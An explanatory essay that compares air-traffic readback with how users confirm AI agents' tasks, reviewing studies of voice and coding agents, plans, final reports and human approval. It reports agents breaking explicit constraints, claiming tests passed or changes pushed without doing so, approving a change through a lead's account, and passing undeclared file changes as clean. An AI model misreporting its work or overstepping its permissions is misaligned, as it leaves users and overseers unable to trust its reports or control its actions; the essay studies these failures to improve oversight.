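| Restatement | "I'll take down the old checkout page and leave the orders database alone." | Readback | The agent has her words |
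| Plan | "I'll delete the page's files, remove the links to it and run the tests." | Back-brief | The agent is going to delete code she needs |
| Clarifying question | "Should I delete the page or only hide it from customers?" | Request for clarification | Her instruction has two possible meanings |
| Approval request | "May I run this command, which deletes 14 files?" | Request for clearance | What will happen if she agrees |
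| Final report | "I've removed the page. The database is unchanged and all tests pass." | Report on completion | What the agent claims to have done |

None of these closes the loop, because Priya still has to do the hearback, and she may not do it well. The restatement gives her nothing to object to, but the plan and the approval request both mention deleting, so she has a chance to stop it. Some tools also hold a command back until the user agrees, so her answer works like a clearance. That protects her only if the tool holds back the command that matters.

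An agent's confirmation differs from a pilot's readback in three ways. Typed words seldom arrive wrong, so repeating them back catches few errors. The confirmation doesn't bind the agent's later actions. And after the agent confirms an instruction, the instruction can drop out of the text the model works from.

### Typed words and spoken ones

Priya's agent receives "orders database" exactly as she typed it, whereas a pilot can hear 11,000 when the controller said 10,000. An agent that has misunderstood her instruction can therefore repeat it as accurately as one that hasn't, so the repetition doesn't help her tell whether the agent understood.

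A restatement can still expose Priya's own slips. If she typed "new checkout page" when she meant the old one, she may notice when she sees the words again, as a controller may notice a Type II error. A paraphrase such as "I'll delete the old checkout page" would also show her how the agent had interpreted "take down".

Voice agents, which people talk to over the phone or through a device, are the exception. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on simulated calls about flights, healthcare staff matters and IT support. Seven of the systems turn the caller's speech into text before a language model reads it. Of these, the ones that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately also completed more tasks (correlation 0.93). Systems that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others. Seven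 is a small sample, and the systems with better transcription may also have had better language models, though even a good model can't find a booking from a code with one wrong character.

A voice agent has the same problem as a pilot and can use the same remedy of reading details back. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how well this works with three voice systems that had to take down details from callers and could check them by reading them back or asking for a spelling. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

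| System | Details wrong at first | Wrong details that the agent checked | Checked errors that ended up correct | Errors both checked and put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 69% | 66% | 27% | 18% |
| Gemini | 65% | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| Grok | 42% | 94% | 24% | 23% |

American controllers corrected at least 60% of wrong readbacks in every study with complete counts. The comparison with voice agents is loose, because the agents were wrong far more often and some of the details were hard or unfamiliar. Repairing an agent's error also takes more steps, since the caller has to notice and correct it and the agent then has to get the correction right. The agents often repeated the error or made up a replacement. Grok checked almost everything and still corrected fewer than a quarter of its errors, so checking more often was not enough.

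Software can mishear a correction just as it misheard the original words. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a paper on the questions software asks after mishearing speech, gives an example in which the software asked what a speaker had said before "so we". The speaker had said "For I yeah the whistle", and the software transcribed the reply as "For hell yeah, the whistle."

Voice agents can also say a code wrongly. A caller can check the agent's readback of a code the caller supplied, but as Bogavelli and colleagues point out, nothing in the conversation would show the caller that a new confirmation code, which only the agent has, is wrong. To catch that error, the caller would have to read the code back and the agent do the hearback.

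### Broken instructions and missed intentions

If typed words arrive intact, agents must go wrong in other ways. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for these failures in 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents, and collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They distinguish a developer's instructions (what they explicitly asked for) from the developer's intentions (what they wanted).

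In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint. In 27% it acted on a wrong interpretation of the request, and in 23% it misreported the state of its own work. An episode could fall into more than one group.

Having the agent restate the instruction would have done little to prevent the broken constraints. Tang and colleagues attribute about three quarters of them, more than a quarter of all the episodes, to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Others marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required, even after repeated complaints. These agents resemble Monan's 71 crews, who read back the right numbers and then flew different ones. Tang and colleagues did not count how often the agent had acknowledged the constraint before breaking it, but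 any agent that still had the instruction in its context could have repeated it correctly.

Misread intentions are closer to what happened at Haneda. In 44% of these episodes, the developer's request left out something important, and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and the agent built a single page that loaded more content as the reader scrolled. An echo would have contained the word "pagination" under either meaning, but a plan describing the page would have shown the difference before the agent wrote any code.

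These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, so they leave out developers who fixed the code themselves without complaining and those who never noticed a problem. Tang and colleagues used a language model to find and sort the episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. The model was less reliable at identifying causes, matching the experts on 72% of a sample of 100, so the figure of three quarters is approximate.

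Better programming may not solve the problem. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often overall, and the share of episodes that involved faulty code fell, but the shares that involved broken constraints and false reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's rules, because working code is easier to test for.

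### A plan doesn't bind the agent

A pilot who has read back 10,000 feet sets that altitude on the altitude alerter, and the aircraft warns the crew if they leave it. When an agent writes a plan, there is usually no such warning if it departs from the plan. The model chooses each action from the text it has been given, and the plan is only part of that text.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared what coding agents planned with what they did, using 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own projects. They determined what the agents did from the action log, which is kept by the software around the agent and not written by the agent. They could identify both a plan and a log in 2,646 sessions. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had planned.

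That figure could be too high or too low. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted planned steps and actions into six broad types, such as reading, editing and running commands, and counted a step as abandoned only if the agent never took an action of that type. An agent that planned to run the tests but ran some other command therefore counted as keeping to its plan. On the other hand, a language model picked the planned steps out of the agents' text, and when the researchers checked 171 of them by hand, they found that the agent had not stated 33.

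An agent's departure from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). One explanation is that agents often have good reason to change course, as when they read the code and find that a step is unnecessary. Another is that later changes are a poor measure of quality, because a developer who misses a fault won't correct it. If Priya approves a plan, she should expect the agent to depart from it, but she can't judge from the departure alone whether the work is bad.

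These agents wrote their own plans, whereas *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received a plan from someone else. It covered 21,120 attempts by four language models to fix real software bugs, under eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and then check the fix. The software did not enforce this plan.

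The models followed the plan unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easy problems. When told to fix the bug first and write the test afterwards, Devstral-small, a coding model, still tended to write the test first. Without a plan, the agents still went through many of the standard steps, apparently because they had learned them in training. So even an agent that does what the plan says may be repeating a pattern from its training rather than following the instruction. All four models are older or smaller than today's strongest ones, which may follow plans more closely.

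All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. But a plan with a missing step could be worse than no plan, and for two of the models the researchers found no clear link between following the standard plan and fixing the bug.

An agent's work can depart from a correct plan. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent wrote a plan for training and testing a system and another carried it out. Training was limited to 12 hours on a graphics processor, and the plan gave the final tests a separate budget. But the people running the experiment had told the second agent to send all its processor work through a program that applied the 12-hour limit to everything. The agent skipped a test that needed about 3,000 seconds because only 1,184 remained.

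That plan was correct, so reviewing it would not have caught the mistake, which came from a later conflicting instruction. The agent did not ask which one applied. In this case the final report revealed the problem, because the agent listed the test as not done and gave the reason.

### Instructions that drop out

A language model's only memory of a task is the text it receives at each step, which includes the user's instructions, the conversation, the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands. The model can take in only so much text, so on a long task the software around it may have to shorten or remove older parts. If Priya's rule about the orders database is lost this way, the agent carries on without it, and its earlier promise to leave the database alone may be lost too.

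Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of their episodes to lost context. In some, the agent went back to a design that the developer had replaced, or deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. The true share could be higher, because a record of the conversation may not show what text the model still had at each step. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the episodes.

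An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the text the model reads. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suggest that a plan at the start of the text has less influence as error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning build up after it. To test this, they had the software insert the plan again every five steps. All four models then fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. The reminders may have helped the others in some other way, such as keeping them from exploring irrelevant parts of the project.

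This suggests a use for restatements besides catching errors. When an agent restates an instruction, the restatement becomes part of the text that the model works from. Restating Priya's rule about the database just before each risky step might help the agent keep following it, much as the anaesthetists in the simulations were more likely to know a fact they had read back. However, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested reminders inserted by the software, not restatements by the agent.

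Limiting the agent's access is a more reliable way to enforce the rule than a written instruction. If Priya doesn't give the agent the password for the orders database, the rule holds even if the agent forgets her instruction.

### What the final report leaves out

Agents often depart from their plans, so Priya might rely on the final report instead. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the typical agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its report. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

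A short report leaves the reader with little to check, though one that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. Compared with the log, its lists scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports were about equally sparse whether or not the agent had kept to its plan, so a user can't take a sparse report as a sign that the agent departed from it.

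Some agents reported the results of actions they had not taken. One reported "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push command.

How often this happens is unknown. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then compared its verdicts on 99 claims with their own. They agreed with only 56% of its verdicts, and the model judged claims to be supported much more often than they did. They therefore draw no conclusion from the rate it produced.

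When an agent had done what it planned, its report resembled the log of its actions. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. This held after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plans, logs and reports. The measure is coarse, because it compares only the types of action and their order, and most reports contain few claims. The finding also doesn't show that the reports were wrong about the result.

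Even so, it weakens the final report as a check. If an agent's report drifts towards its plan, the two will agree even when neither matches the work. Priya could take that agreement as confirmation, even though the same agent wrote both.

Tang and colleagues found that developers also encountered false reports. In 28% of the episodes in which an agent misreported its work, it had also broken an explicit constraint. Typically, the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set, although the conversation contained evidence that it had not.

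Priya therefore needs evidence the agent didn't write. For a claim about an action, such as deleting a file, she can check the action log. For a claim about a result, such as "all tests pass", she has to find the action that verified it or run the tests herself. If she can read the log, she can also see whether any command touched the orders database.

### A readback with a missing line

The study by Liu, Wang and colleagues also comes closest to a readback experiment with AI agents. It is based on a real project in which an engineer spent four months building a system for a team in a large company. The system turns questions in everyday language into SQL, a language for querying databases. The researchers used the project's records to list 17 requirements and six questions that the customer had left open.

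A language model then played the customer, using that list, and opened with a vague request that left out 14 to 17 of the requirements. The agent could ask questions and inspect files before submitting a numbered document listing what the customer needed. Fifteen models each took the agent's role 30 times.

A second language model, not the one playing the customer, then did the readback by comparing each line of the document with the customer's list. It marked a line as confirmed if the list supported it, corrected it if the list contradicted it, and otherwise marked it "can't say". The table shows how this works with four of the customer's positions and some invented lines.

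| The customer's position | Line the agent submits | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of test answers must be correct | "At least 60% accuracy on the test questions" | Confirmed |
| The database may reject no more than 10% of queries | "Up to 20% of queries may fail" | Corrected to 10% |
| Undecided whether the system may change data | "The system must only read data" | Can't say |
| Nine answers in ten must arrive within 15 seconds | No line | No mark |

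The check works well for the three lines the agent wrote. It confirms that one requirement is right, and it shows the agent that another is wrong and that it made up the third. But the check only compares each of the agent's lines with the customer's list, so it misses the time limit, which the agent left out. Once the agent has dealt with the three marks, the document looks complete. Even a document with a single correct line would come back with every line confirmed.

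This kind of loss was common. Across all runs, the customer disclosed 4,122 of the requirements that the opening request had left out, and the agents' documents omitted or contradicted 874 of them (21.2%). The line-by-line check can catch the contradictions but not the omissions, and Liu, Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 874 were of each kind. In one run, an agent using xAI's Grok 4.7 got 82% of the requirements right but left out the limits on response time, which were among the three tests that the finished system had to pass.

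Finding an omission requires checking in the opposite direction, from each item on the customer's list to the document. The researchers could count the missing requirements because they had such a list from a finished project. A controller's flight strip is a similar list with only a few items, so the controller can notice when a pilot leaves out the altitude. Even then, controllers don't always ask for what is missing.

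A real customer seldom has a complete list of requirements. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend that a person review the requirements the agent has gathered, but a reviewer who reads down the document is also checking it line by line. The reviewer would do better to list every requirement the customer mentioned in the conversation and look for each one in the document.

The counts rely on judgements by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also did the readback. A person checked its decisions on 51 requirements from three runs and agreed with 36 (71%) about whether the document had captured them. Its errors partly cancelled out, as it judged 35 requirements captured and the person judged 32. The overall rate may therefore be more reliable than any single mark. But a user who receives a "confirmed" needs that particular mark to be right, and an error rate of about three in ten gives little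 reassurance.

### What questions add

Rereading the conversation would still not reveal requirements that never came up in it. The agents' documents omitted or misstated 2,823 of the requirements withheld from the opening requests, and the customer had never mentioned 1,949 of these (69%). A readback can only repeat what the sender has already said, so the agent would have had to ask about those requirements.

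Models that captured less than half of the withheld requirements stopped to ask questions only two to four times per run on average. But which questions an agent asked mattered more than how many. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 asked nine times on average and its successor, Opus 5.5, asked between five and six times, yet both captured about 81% of the requirements.

A good question can also show that the customer hasn't decided something. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol knew that answers had to arrive within 15 seconds and asked when the timer should start and stop. The customer had no answer, so the agent recorded the question as open. When an agent later built the system, nine in ten answers arrived within 16.2 seconds, which missed the limit by about a second. That time included the whole request to the model but not running the query on the database, a definition the customer had never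 agreed to. Because the document listed the question as open, the customer could see that the result depended on it and decide what the 15 seconds should cover.

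## Whether people notice when an agent has confirmed the wrong task

Priya can stop her agent from deleting the old checkout page's files only if she reads its plan and realises what deleting them would mean. Several research groups have tested how well people do this kind of hearback, mostly by giving them work an agent had got wrong and counting how often they noticed the error.

### What the user has to compare

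A controller compares a few spoken words with a clearance given seconds earlier, but an agent's user may have pages to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent works through a web browser. The system shows the user a plan, a description of every action and a series of screenshots. Nine of the 12 complained that this material was wordy, repetitive or hard to understand.

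Agents' plans and reports, unlike pilots' readbacks, have no standard form, and users disagree about what a clear one looks like. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people compare Magentic-UI's full display with three shorter summaries. Each of the four formats was the favourite of at least one participant and the least favourite of at least one other.

Users may also not have decided exactly what they want. One participant in the first study asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that five were enough. Others changed their orders after seeing the menu. Users also have nothing to compare an agent's assumption with if they have never thought about the detail it concerns. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, the agent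 assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed.

An agent may need approval at any moment, often while the user is doing something else. A tool that required approval for every action would interrupt the user about 60 times in a typical coding session.

### How often people accept wrong work

The closest equivalent of a controller's catch rate comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with basic programming skills six small tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed a test, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two it passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

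Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the fault. But when they caught a fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Skilled programmers caught 57% of the silent faults, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so programming skill seems to help more.

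A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults right after a task that failed a test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the fault. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Better displays may not solve the problem. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface to help people find errors. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent, four with this interface and four with the usual display. Half of the answers were wrong.

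With the new interface, participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.9% with the usual one, and took about 40 seconds less to identify a wrong answer. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.82 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.64). The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people using the usual interface had rejected.

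The rise in confidence is uncertain because it compares only 11 misses with 11 others, but there is a plausible reason for it. The researchers marked the requirements according to the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met one, the interface showed a green tick. Relying on the tick therefore gave participants no independent check of the agent's claim.

| Who checked | What was wrong | Errors | Share caught |
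|---|---|---|---|
| En route controllers, 1993 | Pilots' readbacks | 27 | 89% |
| Approach controllers, 1996 | Pilots' readbacks | 81 | 60% |
| Users in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either interface | An agent's answers | 24 for each interface | 54% |
| Programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its tests | 71 | 39% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because a wrong digit is much easier to check than a program. Errors were also common in the experiments. Users of a reliable agent will come to expect correct work, as controllers do, and may then catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment described checking the agent's work at first and stopping after it had done well. But Priya has more reason to check changes to her own shop than a participant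 has to check an exercise.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many coding tools require the user's approval before they run certain commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they respond to such requests for seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords or other secrets. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely.

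Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more freely, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

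The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. It doesn't show how often a careless approval let through something harmful.

Developers who checked diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which lists ways to support oversight, recommends showing a finished piece of work as a single diff so that the user can judge related actions together. That could have helped Priya, since a request to delete one file looks harmless when she can't see the other 13.

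Watching every step isn't a realistic alternative. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turned a person from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

A tool could instead ask only about actions that the user can't undo. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder. Asking about those would mean an average of one request every five sessions. But no list can include every harmful action, and misunderstandings often involve actions that look harmless. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

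An approval in the record may not have come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology start-up that had begun to require someone other than the author to approve changes. Of the 263 changes the company then accepted into its main code, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

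### When to ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the best moments to involve the user. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking a trip and filling a shopping basket. The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it had carried out. In one case the list read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed the agent had selected 9 July.

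A user who checks only the list would approve that booking. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake. According to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. This log was a description for the user, so it could be wrong in a way that a plain record of commands and their results would not be.

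Most of the participants disliked having to wait until the end to check. They tended to look at the final result and, if it was wrong, go back to the beginning, find the first wrong step, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. Zhou and colleagues built a model of how long this takes. For a stretch of work between two checks, the expected time is roughly:

time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the steps from there)

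One test task had 12 image-editing steps, each with a 91% chance of success, so the agent would finish without an error only 32% of the time. If it makes its first mistake at step 3 and the user checks at the end, it has to redo ten steps, which takes 100 seconds at ten seconds a step. If the user checks after step 4, it redoes two steps in 20 seconds. But every check takes time even when nothing is wrong, so the model computes the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

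Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, using simulated agents. Participants took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and almost nothing when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

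The experiment measured time and preference, not how many errors people missed. The model assumes that they miss none, so once the user approves a step, it treats all earlier steps as correct and never sends the user back to them. But in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. If that happens at a check, the user approves the error by mistake, much as a controller confirms a wrong readback by saying nothing.

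Participants also had unusually good reason to check for errors, since six of the seven runs each of them supervised contained one. With a more accurate agent, the model would prompt fewer checks, and most would find nothing wrong. Controllers miss errors in similar conditions.

### A claim that confirmation removes the risk

Some designers rely on the user's confirmation as a safeguard. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses a large language model (LLM) to turn an operator's spoken orders into a plan for a group of drones. The operator can see a summary of the plan, the reasoning behind it and the code that would fly the drones, and nothing runs until the operator confirms. Ji and colleagues describe this as "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution".

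The claim is reasonable if read narrowly. The code that the operator approved goes straight to the drones, so the model cannot change it on the way. That is an advantage over the agents that listed one action and carried out another. But if the operator approves a wrong plan, the error also goes straight to the drones.

Ji and colleagues tested the system in a simulator with ten operators, who each tried four methods at ten disaster sites. When the system carried out its first plan without asking, 62 of 100 missions succeeded. When operators could review the plan and send it back, 94 succeeded. When operators programmed the missions by hand, 87 succeeded. This is good evidence that operators' feedback helps, but it isn't a complete safeguard, since six missions still failed.

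Ji and colleagues report that the system produced a successful new plan in 97% of the cases that operators flagged, which excludes every fault the operators missed. They don't report how many faulty plans the operators approved, which we would need to test the claim.

Checking plans may not account for the whole improvement either. Half of the 38 failures without feedback happened because drones flew into areas of dangerous wind, which appeared only after the first minute. An operator who approved a plan before then could not have known where those areas would be. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the drones to avoid one area. That instruction adds new information rather than correcting a misunderstanding.

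The operators also had an easier comparison to make than Priya does. Every mission had the same three goals and the same limits on height and distance, so they knew what a correct plan had to contain.

### A better confirmation for deleting files

Suppose Priya tells her agent, "Delete the old product photos, we're running out of space." She means photos of products she no longer sells. The agent takes "old" to mean photos nobody has changed for two years, including photos of some of her best sellers. If it answers, "I'll delete the old product photos to free up space," she will probably agree.

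The table shows a fuller confirmation. The figures are invented.

| Part | What the agent writes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumed | "I took 'old' to mean unchanged for two years. 310 of these photos show products still on sale." | Mixed evidence from users |
| The values that matter | "I'll remove 1,240 photos (3 GB) from the product photos folder." | Reasoning from the loop |
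| What it won't touch | "I won't change the banner photos, the orders database or the backups." | A small test of a related idea |
| What to check afterwards | "I'll move the photos to a holding folder for 30 days. You'll get a list of every file that changed, and the action log." | A case study and expert advice |

The assumption comes first because Priya and the agent differ on it, and she may not read to the end. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with a summary that listed requirements and assumptions, compared with 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. But the two formats were tested on different tasks, and the later interface, which also listed assumptions, didn't help people catch more errors.

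The agent should therefore state its assumption, but Priya could still overlook it. Deleting photos "unchanged for two years" might sound sensible to her, but deleting 310 photos of products still on sale should not. The agent has to check the shop's catalogue to find that number. It could also ask, "Should I keep or delete photos of products still on sale?", which Priya can't answer with a quick "yes". This advice is based only on reasoning.

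The values let the user catch a misunderstanding, as an ordinary readback does. If Priya knows that she has dropped only about 50 products, 1,240 photos will look like too many. The numbers should come from a dry run, in which the software lists the files that a command would delete without deleting them. Otherwise the agent could describe one set of files and delete another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends dry runs, plan previews and confirmation before irreversible steps, but only as design advice. Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether previews of an action's effects improve decisions or only increase confidence.

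The best evidence for having an agent say what it won't touch is a pilot on 76 pairs of harmless tasks by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom describe. When the instructions ended by stating what the coding agent was and wasn't allowed to do, it never went beyond the request. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. But the agent received those limits in its instructions, and an agent might not keep as well to limits it wrote itself. The agent's list of what it won't touch still gives Priya something to correct, but she could easily overlook a missing item unless she thinks of what she wants protected and looks for each one.

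Abdo and Brom describe a way to check an agent's work afterwards, which they used on their own projects. Each task named the files that the agent could change. Before a round of work, the system recorded the name, size and time of last change of every file in the project's main folder. After each block of tasks, it compared that record with a new one. The agent changed only one file in that folder that it hadn't declared, and the comparison caught it.

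The weakness was that the agent coordinating the work also judged the comparisons. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, mostly because Abdo and Brom had made requests along the way or because the surrounding software had written files. The rules required it to stop work every time, but it stopped in only four of those cases. It also passed some undeclared changes as clean. Priya would do better to have ordinary software compare the lists and stop the agent if they don't match. The comparison should also cover more than the photos folder, because Abdo and Brom's method couldn't detect changes elsewhere.

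The action log also records actions that the file lists leave out, such as a command that sent the photos to another company's server. But only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

If Priya approves the two-year rule by mistake, the file lists and the log will both match what she approved, so neither will show the misunderstanding. She will discover it when a customer tells her that a best seller has no picture. She can put the photos back because they are still in the holding folder.
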